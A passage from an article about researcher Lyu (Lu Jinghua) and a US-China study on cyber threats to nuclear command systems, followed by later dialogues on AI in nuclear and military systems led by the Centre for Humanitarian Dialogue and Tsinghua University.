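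The most ambitious idea was a promise by each country not to hack the core of the other's NC3. The authors suggested three versions. The two governments could agree on a general list of forbidden targets, such as command posts and early-warning satellites. Each could instead give the other its own list. Or they could exchange no list, and a country that found an intruder in a core system would tell the other side, which would then withdraw. The last version would reveal the least in advance, but a country that used it would have to show its rival that it had detected the intrusion and that the system mattered.

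Chinese participants generally welcomed such a pledge. They believed the United States was able and willing to attack Chinese command systems, and that a promise not to would reduce the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons and keep them on higher alert. They also said China was not inclined to attack American NC3 because they doubted it could do so as effectively, so by their account China would have given up little by making the pledge.

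Most American experts found the proposal inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, and did not want to give up a means of stopping its missiles. They also doubted that China would keep the promise, and neither side could verify that the other was keeping it. The proposal was a narrow version of the mutual self-restraint Lyu had argued for in 2018, limited to the most dangerous targets.

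The positions were reversed on hackers outside the two governments. American experts wanted each country to restrain groups that acted under its direction, worked from its territory or used its tools, and also to restrain allies it had influence over. Chinese experts doubted this was feasible in the political climate of the time. Each side seems to have preferred restraints that it expected to limit the other side more than itself.

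The authors also proposed smaller steps, such as letting only the leaders who could authorise nuclear use approve a cyber attack on NC3 during a conflict. Governments already reserve decisions to attack nuclear weapons for the highest level, but the authors were not sure that this covered cyber attacks. American participants also suggested that each side hold secret exercises to learn how its own operations might go wrong.

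All the participants agreed that the two governments should quickly start talking about cyber risks to NC3, although some Chinese experts feared that the United States, as the stronger party, would gain more. The study lists possible channels, including the high-level Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, the memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air and, as Lyu had proposed in 2019, the defence hotline. Some were not in use. The two joint staffs had opened a dialogue in 2017 and suspended it in 2018, and by 2021 the countries were holding no meaningful discussions on cyber security.

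The governments also disagreed about where to begin. Chinese officials thought trust had to come before agreements on specific problems, while American officials thought specific actions created trust. The United States also wanted China to admit that it had offensive cyber capabilities, and China wanted the United States to admit that American capabilities were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate.

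### Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a minor subject in the study. The authors expected nuclear states to add it gradually to their warning, reconnaissance and command systems. They thought this would make the systems harder to understand, even for the people who run them, and increase the risk that a country mistakes a fault for an attack. A government that had lost confidence in its NC3 might then respond badly by relying more on AI to analyse information and make decisions.

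They cited "Dead Hand" as a warning. Moscow developed this system in the late 1970s and early 1980s to launch nuclear weapons automatically in extreme circumstances. They did not test any of these claims, and their only proposals for AI were to take great care and give the subject more attention.

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). The agreement does not cover AI that analyses warnings before a leader decides, which was a large part of the seven authors' concern. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that a complete ban on AI in NC3 was unrealistic and that the two countries should look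 for limits both could accept.

### What Lyu said about the study

Lyu made two brief comments of her own to the South China Morning Post, which spelled her name Lu Jinghua. She said that because it is hard to tell who an intruder is and what they want, China and the United States tend to assume the worst about each other's attacks, and might even blame each other for a third party's attack. She also suggested that the two countries could discuss the subject through existing channels, such as the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue and the defence hotline, instead of signing a new agreement.

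Lu Chuanying told the newspaper that a legal ban on such attacks would be the best solution. But he thought the two sides trusted each other too little to agree on one, and that nobody could verify it because tracing an intruder was "nearly impossible". He also pointed out that countries publish the causes of air crashes so that others can take precautions, but nuclear states do not share what they learn about faults in their systems.

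Lyu's suggestion avoids the need for verification and fits her 2020 remarks on hotlines. But a hotline helps only if each side believes the other. If a Chinese officer called about an intrusion, the Americans would probably deny responsibility, and they would have reason to do so whether they were spying, preparing an attack or not involved at all.

### The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and Tsinghua University

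In 2021 Lyu joined the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), an organisation in Geneva that mediates in armed conflicts and arranges unofficial talks. HD was founded in 1999, has more than 300 staff and has worked in China since 2008. As of April 2024, its biographical note on Lyu gave her research interests but no job title, and listed her as a guest researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

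The China programme at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) covers much of what she had written about. HD has brought Chinese and American experts together to discuss maritime security, nuclear risks and "rules of the road" for the military use of AI, but it does not say which of its staff take part.

HD's best-known work on military AI is a draft code of conduct. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, the draft came out of two years of consultations among experts from China, the United States, Europe and Latin America. The experts included academics and former officials who had worked in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, law and weapons design. HD held the talks in private so that participants could move away from their governments' public positions. It hoped to find common ground before AI became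 too widespread in military systems for limits to be practical.

In its announcement, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) reported that the experts agreed on a modest point, that considering restrictions like those in the draft could make such systems safer and escalation less likely. HD describes the participants' backgrounds but does not name them, so its account does not show whether Lyu was involved.

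Conversations of this kind can be tense. A senior official told DefenseScoop (2024) that, in a US-China discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected to a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The senior official thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

HD and the Tsinghua centre also held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes two of the scenarios they discussed. In one, a military AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military target, and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate about the incident. In the other, an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm on land, and the experts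 had to consider whether the system, its operators or their superiors were responsible.

The participants recommended introducing confidence-building measures in stages, starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliability. They also wanted governments to tell each other quickly about serious incidents, and to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical moments so that people had time to think. These ideas resemble the notifications and crisis links that Lyu had proposed for cyber operations, but the summary does not name the participants or attribute any of the recommendations to her.

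The Tsinghua centre has separately held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. Xiao and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the Chinese and American presidents had agreed in Beijing the previous month to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xiao and colleagues' collection includes an essay by Lu Chuanying, Lyu's co-author on the nuclear study, but none by Lyu.
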